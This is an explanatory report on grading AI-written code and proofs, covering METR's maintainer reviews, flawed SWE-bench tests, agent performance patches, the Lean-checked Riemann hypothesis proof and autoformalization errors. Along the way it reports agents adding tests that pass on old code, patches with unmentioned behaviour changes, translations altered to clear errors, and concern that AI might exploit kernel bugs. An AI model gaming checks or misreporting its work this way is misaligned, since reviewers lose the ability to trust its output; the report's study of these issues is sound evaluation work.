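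To test how consistent maintainers are, METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so expert labels are noisy here, as they were for claims in research reports. Most of the disagreement seems to be about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average.

METR therefore divided the AI systems' acceptance rates by 0.68. Its published averages imply that about 57.6% of the AI systems' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 22.7%, if we count every attempt that failed the tests as a rejection. The adjusted gap is

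57.6 − 22.7/0.68 ≈ 24.2 percentage points

Without the adjustment, the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate is 34.9 points. The maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment. METR summarizes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches.

The adjustment is imprecise because the 68% baseline comes from only 47 human patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which by itself would allow a gap of 16 to 29 points, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognized some human patches, since those are now part of their projects. If that made them more lenient, the baseline is too high and the AI patches are somewhat better than they appear.

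The gap also varied by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer reviewing patches, so we can't tell whether pytest has higher standards or just had a stricter reviewer.

### Why maintainers refused patches

METR sorted most rejections into three groups. Some patches didn't solve the problem or had bugs of their own, some solved it but broke other code, and some had poor code quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Patches in the first two groups passed the tests even though they didn't work. Those in the third group may have worked, and the tests weren't designed to check code quality.

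The reasons patches failed changed as models improved. Maintainers accepted hardly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's failed attempts passed the tests and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Claude models. This suggests that a model can score better on the tests without saving maintainers much work.

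Maintainers in this study rejected a patch by requesting changes, and the AI systems had no chance to respond, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. It also found weak signs that the gap between test scores and acceptance was growing, with adjusted acceptance rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. That difference was no longer significant when METR looked only at models that were the best available at their release.

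The choice of grader greatly affects forecasts. METR often describes a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. The exact figures are unstable because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but the length is clearly shorter when maintainers do the grading.

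### What real merge decisions measure

The number of AI-written patches that real projects merge is not a measure of quality alone, because maintainers accept or reject patches for many other reasons. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) lists duplicates and reviewers who abandon a patch among the main causes of rejection in earlier research. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites findings that 61.4% of AI agents' pull requests have no record of human review, and that only 35.7% of rejected ones show a clear failure by the agent.

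*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 patches in which AI agents tried to make software faster or less wasteful. Projects that had merged at most 40% of agents' earlier pull requests accepted 33% of these patches, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Patches that changed tests were accepted no more often than patches that didn't (55% against 58%).

In the crewAI project, an AI agent called Devin proposed deleting two lines of code. No maintainer approved the patch, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines, got approval within seven minutes and merged the change. METR's maintainers didn't know who had written a patch, so whether the author was a human or an AI should have affected their decisions much less.

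### Tests that reject good fixes

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, looked for the opposite error. It covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team checked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
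|---|---|
| The tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| The tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

One problem requires a tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original developers wrote a function named get_annotation, and the tests import it by name. The description doesn't include that name, so a working solution with a differently named function fails. Another problem comes from a patch that fixed three bugs in sympy, a mathematics library. The tests check all three fixes, including two for bugs the description omits.

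A model that remembers the original fix can also pass tests like these when an equally good fix written from scratch would fail. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and in its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

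The audit found flaws in at least 16% of the full benchmark (82 of 500 problems). If the flawed problems are as hard as OpenAI thinks, a system without inside knowledge should struggle to score much above 84%. Yet Mercor, a data company, lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.9% on the benchmark and 78.7% on Mercor's extended version. Memorization may explain part of the difference, though newer models may also be better at guessing what a hidden test requires.

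OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and then audited it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because the closer review didn't cover the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

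Some of those tasks had tests that were too lenient. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI agents chose it for only 4.1%, so the agents seem to have been worse at noticing what a test fails to check.

### Why METR found only one false rejection

METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. A maintainer would accept a failed patch for only one of the problems (3.7%). At first sight, this rate contradicts OpenAI's 59.4%.

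The two samples are very different. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, where broken tests are most likely to turn up. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, and METR didn't choose them at random. They may include ordinary mistakes on problems with good tests.

The two figures also count different things. OpenAI counted problems with a flaw, even if a given patch would have been wrong anyway, while METR counted problems where a particular patch failed the tests but a maintainer would still have merged it. Maintainers turned down about a third of the good human patches, so they would probably also turn down some correct AI patches that failed because of a bad test.

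METR's result covers only 27 problems, so it can't rule out a false rejection rate as high as about 18%. If maintainers would have merged 18% of the failed attempts, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 13, but the finding about patches that passed the tests would not change. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified problems were flawed, which now looks too low.

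### Screening tests before using them

In *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to remove over-specific tests before scoring any AI agents. In their benchmark, agents have to find and fix bugs in 100 projects without any bug reports. A fair test has to accept any reasonable fix, so three AI models from different developers reviewed the tests for about 9,000 candidate bugs. All three approved the tests in 76% of cases, and Lieret and colleagues discarded the rest. The best agent fixed only 4.7% of the benchmark's 4,068 bugs, mostly because it didn't find the others.

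The discarded tests show how easily a developer can write one that is too strict:

- A test for SciPy, a scientific library, required the exact error message "'a' must be 1-dimensional." A fix with a differently worded message would fail.
- A test for MLflow, a machine-learning tool, called a helper function that the original patch had happened to introduce.
- A test for pip, which installs Python packages, required the version number 2.18.1 to come back as (2, 18). A fix that returned (2, 18, 1) would be just as correct.

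A test for NumPy, another scientific library, passed the screening. It requires a certain type of error when a program tries to change protected data, but the error message can have any wording.

Some overly strict tests probably remain. In a later check, an AI agent searched each project for evidence to justify every detail its tests required, and it couldn't find enough for about 12% of the bugs. In an easier version of the task, GPT-5.6 Sol received the bug reports and the lines to change, and worked on one bug at a time. It fixed 87.3% of the bugs in 20 projects. Overly strict tests can therefore have blocked at most 12.7% of the fixes, and some of those failures were probably the model's own mistakes.

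### Tests that pass without the fix

A test can also be too weak to show that a patch made the code faster. Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 of the merged performance fixes, all with changes to tests. For 28 of them, the tests could also run on the old code, and for 17 they passed on it. In one example, an agent sped up a function that handles file paths and added a test requiring it to process 100 paths within 100 milliseconds. The old code took about 0.04 milliseconds, so it could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

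Eighteen of the fixes delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, three delivered a smaller one, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the fixes changed the software's behaviour in a way their descriptions didn't mention. For example, one changed a permission system so that a failed condition on one role could block access that a parent role had granted. None of the merged tests covered the inputs that revealed these changes.

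Qi and colleagues chose fixes that were easy to re-run. Such fixes tend to be small, so the failure rate may be lower elsewhere. But people had accepted all 30 fixes. A maintainer reading a patch can miss a slowdown or a rare error, just as a test can, so METR's acceptance rates probably include some patches that don't work properly.

### Complaints that can become checks

Many of the maintainers' complaints can be checked without a human reading every patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) turned such complaints into automatic checks. FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The table shows the main kinds of check and some likely gaps.

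| Complaint | Automatic check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The patch breaks other code | Run the project's existing tests | Behaviour that no test covers |
| It ignores the project's style | Run the project's build and style tools | Code that follows the rules but is hard to read |
| It changes too much | Limit which files and how many lines it may change | A small change that is still unnecessary |
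| Its new tests prove nothing | Run them on the old code, where they must fail | Tests that fail there for an unrelated reason |
| It doesn't fit the design of the code | Have a language model compare it with a written criterion | Objections that nobody wrote down |

Running new tests on the old code would have exposed the 17 uninformative cases that Qi and colleagues found, but it wouldn't have been enough. The tests for the other 11 fixes failed on the old code, but only two failed because the code was too slow.

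Blocking a patch over any style warning can be too strict. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that many merged patches had introduced new warnings from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so maintainers evidently tolerate some warnings. FrontierCode gives a patch zero if it fails any blocker, meaning a criterion a maintainer would insist on. Lesser criteria affect the score only for patches that pass every blocker.

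FrontierCode is also designed to avoid rejecting good patches. When a task has many valid solutions, a language model adapts the tests to the names and wording that the patch uses. This would help with the get_annotation problem, but the model could adapt a test so much that a faulty patch passes. Each task's creator also tries to pass the tests with a lazy, incorrect solution, then writes a correct solution unlike the original to see whether the tests wrongly reject it.

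Design complaints are the hardest to automate. One FrontierCode task requires a function, LOG_WARNING, that prints every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly to the error stream. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed where LOG_WARNING sends its output, only the first line would go to the new place. FrontierCode fails the patch for this, which it can do only because a maintainer had thought about how the code might change.

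Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest when Cognition published FrontierCode in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Mercor lists the same model at 88.5% on SWE-bench Verified, but FrontierCode's higher standards explain only part of the difference, because its tasks are also harder. Cognition has since revised the benchmark, and its public leaderboard now shows version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

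These scores are some of the best evidence on how well 2026 models meet maintainers' standards, but they aren't an update of METR's result, because FrontierCode's maintainers wrote the criteria in advance, while METR's maintainers read each patch and could object to anything they saw. Code that is bad in a way no maintainer anticipated can still score well on FrontierCode.

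## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, whereas a test suite checks a patch only on chosen inputs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof has about 17 million lines of code and no accompanying paper. Other mathematicians certified it the next day, although probably nobody had followed the whole argument.

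The hypothesis dates from 1859. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, which starts from the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

This sum is finite only if the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other complex numbers. The values of s where ζ(s) = 0, called its zeros, determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. Some zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, all the others have real part 1/2.

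### A proof in three lines

This is a complete Lean proof that adding a natural number to itself gives an even number:

```
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) :
    ∃ k : Nat, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, (Nat.two_mul n).symm⟩
```

The first two lines state that for every natural number n, there is a natural number k such that n + n = 2k. The third line proves this by setting k = n, citing a library theorem that 2n = n + n, and reversing the equation. If k were set to n + 1 instead, the theorem would no longer fit the statement and Lean would report an error.

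In longer proofs, the author usually writes commands that tell Lean how to find the steps, and Lean expands these commands into an explicit proof like the third line. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against fixed rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics. A proof can cite anything in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which has nearly 300,000 theorems.

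An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Its three standard axioms let mathematicians treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, pick an element from any nonempty collection, and treat related objects as equal. Anyone can add another axiom, so someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line by citing that axiom. A careful check therefore includes listing the axioms that a proof uses.

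Splitting works better for a proof than for a treatment plan, because the theorem must be true if every step is valid. But if the verifier accepts even one invalid step, the whole proof can fail. One checker counted 1,468,418 declarations (mostly definitions and theorems) in Alpöge's proof and the parts of Mathlib it uses. A verifier that was right about 99.99% of them would still misjudge about 147, so splitting a proof this finely is useful only with a verifier that almost never errs.

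### Buzzard's four criteria

The certificate is *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement published by the Lean and Mathlib communities on 21 November. It applies four criteria from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London. He published them eight days before Alpöge's release, mainly for code written by AI systems. The theorem has to be stated correctly, the code has to compile, the code has to prove the theorem as stated, and the proof has to be valid.

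The first criterion needs human judgment, but Mathlib already contained a statement that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. According to this statement, any complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or a negative even number.

Even a statement this short is easy to get slightly wrong. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but every function in Lean needs a value everywhere. Mathlib's construction divides by zero there, and Lean defines the result of division by zero as 0, so ζ(1) comes out at about −0.977. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, explain that Loeffler's first version of the statement didn't exclude s = 1, and that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, s = 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would have been false for a reason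 unrelated to prime numbers. The omission turned out to be harmless, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that examines the statement clause by clause, has a Lean proof that the versions with and without the exclusion are equivalent.

Alpöge's release proves five theorems, and a person has to read only about twenty lines to see what they state. Two of the theorems concern ζ. The other three extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions, a family of similar functions, and their statements come from the release, not Mathlib. Two of these three cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. If they also allowed a real part of 0, they would be false, because some L-functions have zeros there. The certificate covers only the statement about ζ, but *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to an explanation of why the other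 statements are correct.

This case was favourable because people with no part in the proof had written and vetted the main statement before the proof existed. Formal statements of other problems can be much longer. Buzzard mentions a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. Someone would have to read those lines before trusting that a proof of the statement settles the conjecture, and reading them would be harder if an AI system had written them.

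The second criterion is that the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Size alone can make this difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. By the time of the Riemann certificate, dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code.

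The third criterion guards against code that proves a different statement under the right name. A library could, for example, change a definition so that a theorem called "riemannHypothesis" became trivial to prove. To rule this out, the community wrote a separate file that contains the correct statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library matches this statement exactly.

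For the fourth criterion, several checkers examined the proof itself. Lean code can run programs while it compiles, so malicious code might in theory interfere with a check. The community therefore exported the finished proof to a data file with no executable code and gave the checkers that file.

### Sutherland's log

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, recorded the checks as he ran them. The table shows the main results from his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as of 22:05 UTC on the day of the release.

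| Check | Problem it could reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules (files of code) | Missing or broken code | No errors |
| List the axioms behind the five theorems | A hidden assumption | Only the three standard axioms |
| Compare the Mathlib files with official copies | An altered definition | All 8,322 identical |
| Compare the theorems with the separate statement file | A proof of something else | All five match |
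| Run every module through Lean's kernel again | A step that had avoided the kernel | All accepted |
| Run three other checkers | A bug in Lean's own kernel | All three accept |

The exported proof is 61.6 gigabytes. A checker called nanoda took about 28 minutes to process it on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over 3 minutes on 64.

Some runs didn't succeed at first. A third checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five modules but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, gave no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. This result is closer to a "not covered" label than to a rejection. The newer con-leche accepted the proof. Two other runs were still in progress when Sutherland updated the page. By the next day, the communities reported that both statement-comparison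 tools agreed and that con-ron had also checked the proof.

The usual method of checking a proof is much slower. Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a rival proof, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who wrote it without AI and claims to prove the generalized hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral supervisor, had been reading the draft for months. Within hours of its posting, other readers had used AI models to find possible problems. Four days later, mathematicians still had not reached a verdict.

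### Bugs in Lean's kernel

Like any program, the kernel can have bugs. A soundness bug lets it accept a proof of a false statement. Lean's developers had long advised people to check important proofs with several kernels, on the assumption that different programmers would rarely make the same mistake. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that few soundness bugs turned up for many years.

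This changed in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs. Lean's developers published two reports on soundness bugs in August alone. The same models were writing huge proofs, so some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, considers the danger theoretical so far. He has never seen an AI agent try this unless someone had told it to.

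More kernels help catch programming mistakes, but all of them implement the same logic. If that logic had a flaw, every kernel could follow the rules correctly and still accept a false theorem. Lean's developers wanted a kernel mathematically proven never to accept a false theorem.

Breitner first tried to build a checker that would justify each step of each proof in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, but it was too slow. Con-leche instead has one general proof that covers everything it will ever accept. This proof interprets statements and proofs as sets, so that a proof of a statement is a member of the statement's set. A false statement corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's close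 supervision.

The consistency proof covers con-leche's code, but a computer runs a version of that code translated by a compiler, which could have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to rewrite con-leche in Rust, another programming language, and proved that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. The two versions use different compilers, which are unlikely to have the same bug. Lean's developers announced both kernels on 15 October, five weeks before Alpöge's release.

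### What the certificate still assumes

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. That is about right for the steps of the proof, though the bugs would also have to let through the same false step. Different people wrote the Lean kernels in different programming languages, so the kernels have less in common than the two AI verifiers in the cardiology study.

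The checks are somewhat circular, however. Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, so a bug in the official kernel could have let through an error in that proof as well. Claude also helped produce both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and one of the kernels that checked it. Nanoda and lean4lean make this circularity less worrying because both are older than con-leche.

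The consistency proof also assumes that a version of set theory somewhat stronger than the standard one is free of contradictions. Hales explains that translating a logic like Lean's into set theory requires the usual axioms plus assumptions about extremely large infinite sets. Few mathematicians are likely to doubt the proof for this reason, since much of modern mathematics also depends on set theory being consistent.

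The other assumption is that Mathlib's definitions of complex numbers, the zeta function and so on are right. All the checkers would accept a valid proof built on a wrong definition. Mathlib's users would probably have noticed an error in such basic definitions, because they rely on them in other work.

### What the proof doesn't explain

A kernel applies the same rules to a new idea and a routine calculation, so its verdict doesn't show which steps matter. Alpöge described his approach in a short note, but experts whom Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* consulted couldn't understand it. One of them wrote that the Lean code was the only reason to take the claim seriously. A full written version existed, but it was more than 250,000 pages long and Alpöge didn't release it.

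Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three results announced the same day by how well people had digested them. The first has a readable paper, and the second has a paper with a clear strategy that still needs to be written up properly. The Riemann proof comes last because it exists only in Lean, and Tao expects it to take some time to digest.

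Mathematicians disagree about whether Alpöge should have released the proof in this state. Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Persiflage (2026), a number theorist, rejects this view in the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*. In the past, a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Persiflage argues that this is no longer true and sees no reason to throw away a correct proof. One reader commented that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem, even though nobody understands all of it. The comparison is imperfect, because the people who wrote each part of that proof presumably understood their part.

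Readers have since worked out the overall shape of Alpöge's argument. Naskręcki (2026), in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides it into 14 components and summarizes it in three stages:

1. The hardest stage shows that certain weighted sums over prime numbers stay below a limit throughout long ranges.
2. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would contradict this limit, so there are none.
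3. The zeta function has a symmetry that would turn any other zero with real part below 1/2 into one above it, so the remaining zeros all have real part exactly 1/2.

Naskręcki's project also had Lean check, separately from the full proof, that the hypothesis follows if the limit in the first stage holds. Mathematicians can therefore look for the main difficulty in the proof of that limit, though they can't learn from this check why the limit holds.

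On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a shorter version, again made with Claude, that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein checked the compact edition's 794 modules, and all six kernels he ran accepted it. The two releases use different versions of Mathlib, and Sutherland notes that nobody has formally checked whether the underlying definitions are equivalent. The shorter proof rewrites the original argument, so it makes that argument easier to study but isn't an independent proof.

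With help from Claude and two other AI systems, Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide for readers used to classical number theory. The 22 November version reduces the Riemann hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it fully proves. The guide is therefore still incomplete, although the Lean proof has no gaps. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians filled a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

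The certificate doesn't cover any of these explanations. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the written proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to its Lean proof, so the Lean check did not establish that the written argument was right. A written version of Alpöge's proof could also fail to match the machine-checked one, so people will have to check it separately.

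## Formal statements that do not say what the mathematician meant

The Riemann proof was easier to certify because experts had vetted its main statement before the proof existed. More often, an AI system also translates the statement into Lean, which researchers call autoformalization. Lean can't check whether the translation means the same thing as the original. A bad translation changes the claim before anyone checks it, as a splitter does when it drops a qualifier from a biography.

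### Three versions of one theorem

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, use the extreme value theorem as an example: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its boundary points, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive.) Lean accepts all three of these translations as well-formed statements:

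| Version | Assumptions | Conclusion | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | K is compact and not empty, f is continuous on K | ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x) | None |
| B | K is compact, f is continuous on K | ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x) | False if K is empty |
| C | K is compact and not empty, f is continuous on K | ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x) | True of every function |

In Version A, there is a point x where f is at least as large as at every other point. Version B is false because an empty set has no such point. Version B is also the most literal translation, because the English sentence doesn't mention empty sets. Mathematicians assume the set is nonempty without thinking about it.

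Version C swaps "there is" and "for every". It requires only that for each point y there is some point x where f is at least as large as it is at y. Choosing x = y always satisfies this, so Version C holds even for functions with no maximum.

Nobody can prove version B, so a failed attempt might reveal the mistake. Version C is more dangerous because it has a one-line proof, which Lean would certify. In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the original meaning.

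### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal AI model on 372 open mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day after finding errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the 722 papers had Lean code. None of the three withdrawn papers did, according to Kevin Buzzard's post on the Xena blog.

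A paper can come with Lean code even though its main theorem hasn't been machine-checked. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems that have it (13%) doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the translations were complete.

Buzzard's example is paper 194, on Lech's conjecture, which has been open since 1960. Rings are systems of objects that can be added and multiplied, and a ring's multiplicity is a number that measures how badly behaved it is. The conjecture is that when one ring extends another in a certain regular way, the multiplicity can't go down. The paper presents a proof of the conjecture in full generality, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers an impressive result in its own right. Someone who compiled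 the code, listed its axioms and ran several kernels would find no fault, but would have confirmed only the corollary. The rest of the conjecture still depends on the written argument.

A Lean expert who compares the code with the paper can spot this kind of mismatch quickly, but a subtle change like the one in version C is harder to notice. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet done the checks systematically, though he had no reason to expect them to fail.

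How much work it takes to check a formal statement depends on its definitions. One paper in the release proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for error. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that takes about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions to state. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked all of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it. That is reasonable evidence, since the theorem would be false if a definition left a group off the list. But a definition that let too many groups onto the list could produce a weaker theorem that is still provable.

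### How often a compiled statement is wrong

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured the problem by giving eight translation systems 227 statements from university textbooks in analysis, topology and algebra. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. The gap between the share of translations that compiled and the share that counted as faithful ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points across the systems. The table shows two of the eight systems making a single attempt, and then GPT-5.2 with extra tools. The version with all the tools had the largest gap of the eight.

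| System | Compiled | Accepted as faithful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 19.8% | 4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 with Lean's error messages | 89.4% | 55.9% | 33.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages, search and a drafting model | 87.2% | 57.7% | 29.5 points |

A small gap is therefore not a sign of a good translator. Gemini's gap is small because most of its attempts didn't compile at all. Error messages helped GPT-5.2 produce many more faithful statements, but also many more unfaithful ones, because one way to get rid of an error is to change what the statement says. In set-ups with error messages, 83% of translations that took one or two steps were accepted, compared with 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. (Harder statements also take more steps, so the repairs may not be the only cause.)

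In one of the faulty translations, the original statement is that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib has to assign an inverse to every square matrix, and it uses the zero matrix for those that have none. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity. GPT-5.2 gave this translation 6 out of 10 and Gemini gave it 10. Three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

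Since people disagree this much, Zhang and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with the majority vote of three reviewers who hadn't seen them. The automatic rule agreed with the majority on 54 of 59 outputs (91.5%) from another system, Aristotle. The reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 translations it accepted, but its rejections were less reliable. When GPT-5.2 had all the tools, the rule rejected 67 of its compiled translations. The reviewers examined all 67 and judged 13 faithful. The other 54 account for 23.8 of the 29.5 points.

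These audits allow a rough correction. The rule accepted 131 of that system's translations. An expert checked a sample of 70 and confirmed 96% of them, which suggests that about 125 of the 131 were faithful. Adding the 13 wrongly rejected ones gives 138 faithful translations out of 227, or 61%. By this estimate, about 30% of the statements that compiled were wrong.

### Newer models and harder mathematics

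The figures for GPT-5.2 are out of date for textbook mathematics. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, given one attempt and no tools, produced translations that compiled for 94% and 96% of the same statements. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% from each. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 rejections and attributed only 4 to translation errors and the rest to the judge, defects in the textbook statements, or both. Claude was partly reviewing its own work, and this kind of review had missed about one error in six in a test against human labels. Still, the judge's mistakes probably account for most of the gap between compiled and accepted translations for these two models.

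This is what one should expect when translators improve and the judge doesn't. Suppose that a share e of the compiled translations is wrong, and that the judge accepts a share m of the wrong ones and rejects a share f of the right ones. Then

share of rejections that are real errors = e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

A judge that misses 10% of wrong translations and rejects 10% of correct ones becomes less useful as translations improve. When 30% of translations are wrong, 79% of its rejections are real errors, but when only 1% are wrong, 8% are. An evaluator who keeps the same judge will eventually find that most rejections are the judge's mistakes.

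Graduate-level mathematics is much harder to translate, partly because the translator must first write the many definitions that Mathlib lacks. For *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) collected about 52,000 theorems, definitions and other items from 103 graduate textbooks. Only 19% of the translations from the best system they tested compiled, and only about half of those were faithful. They didn't test frontier models as translators, so the current figure is probably higher.

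Automatic judges also did worse on this material. One of them, CriticLean, was right about 83% to 86% of the time on two older test sets but only 75% on graduate-level statements. GPT-5.2 reached 80% with examples taken from the same textbooks.

### When the translation repairs the error

All the tests so far start from statements that are supposed to be true. If the original contains an error, a faithful translation has to contain it too. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) calls it "silent correction" when a system turns a false statement into a true one.

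GPT-5.2 slightly altered each of 12,784 reasoning steps, taken from solutions that people had checked, to make it wrong. Three AI judges confirmed that about 98% of the altered steps were wrong. Eight systems translated both versions of each step into formal statements, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If the prover proves the translation of a wrong step, the system that translated it has almost certainly changed its meaning.

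One correct step derived 45 from 3ˣ = 5, and an altered version derived 51. A system called Kimina translated both into Lean, making x a real number in the correct step but a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would certify the wrong answer.

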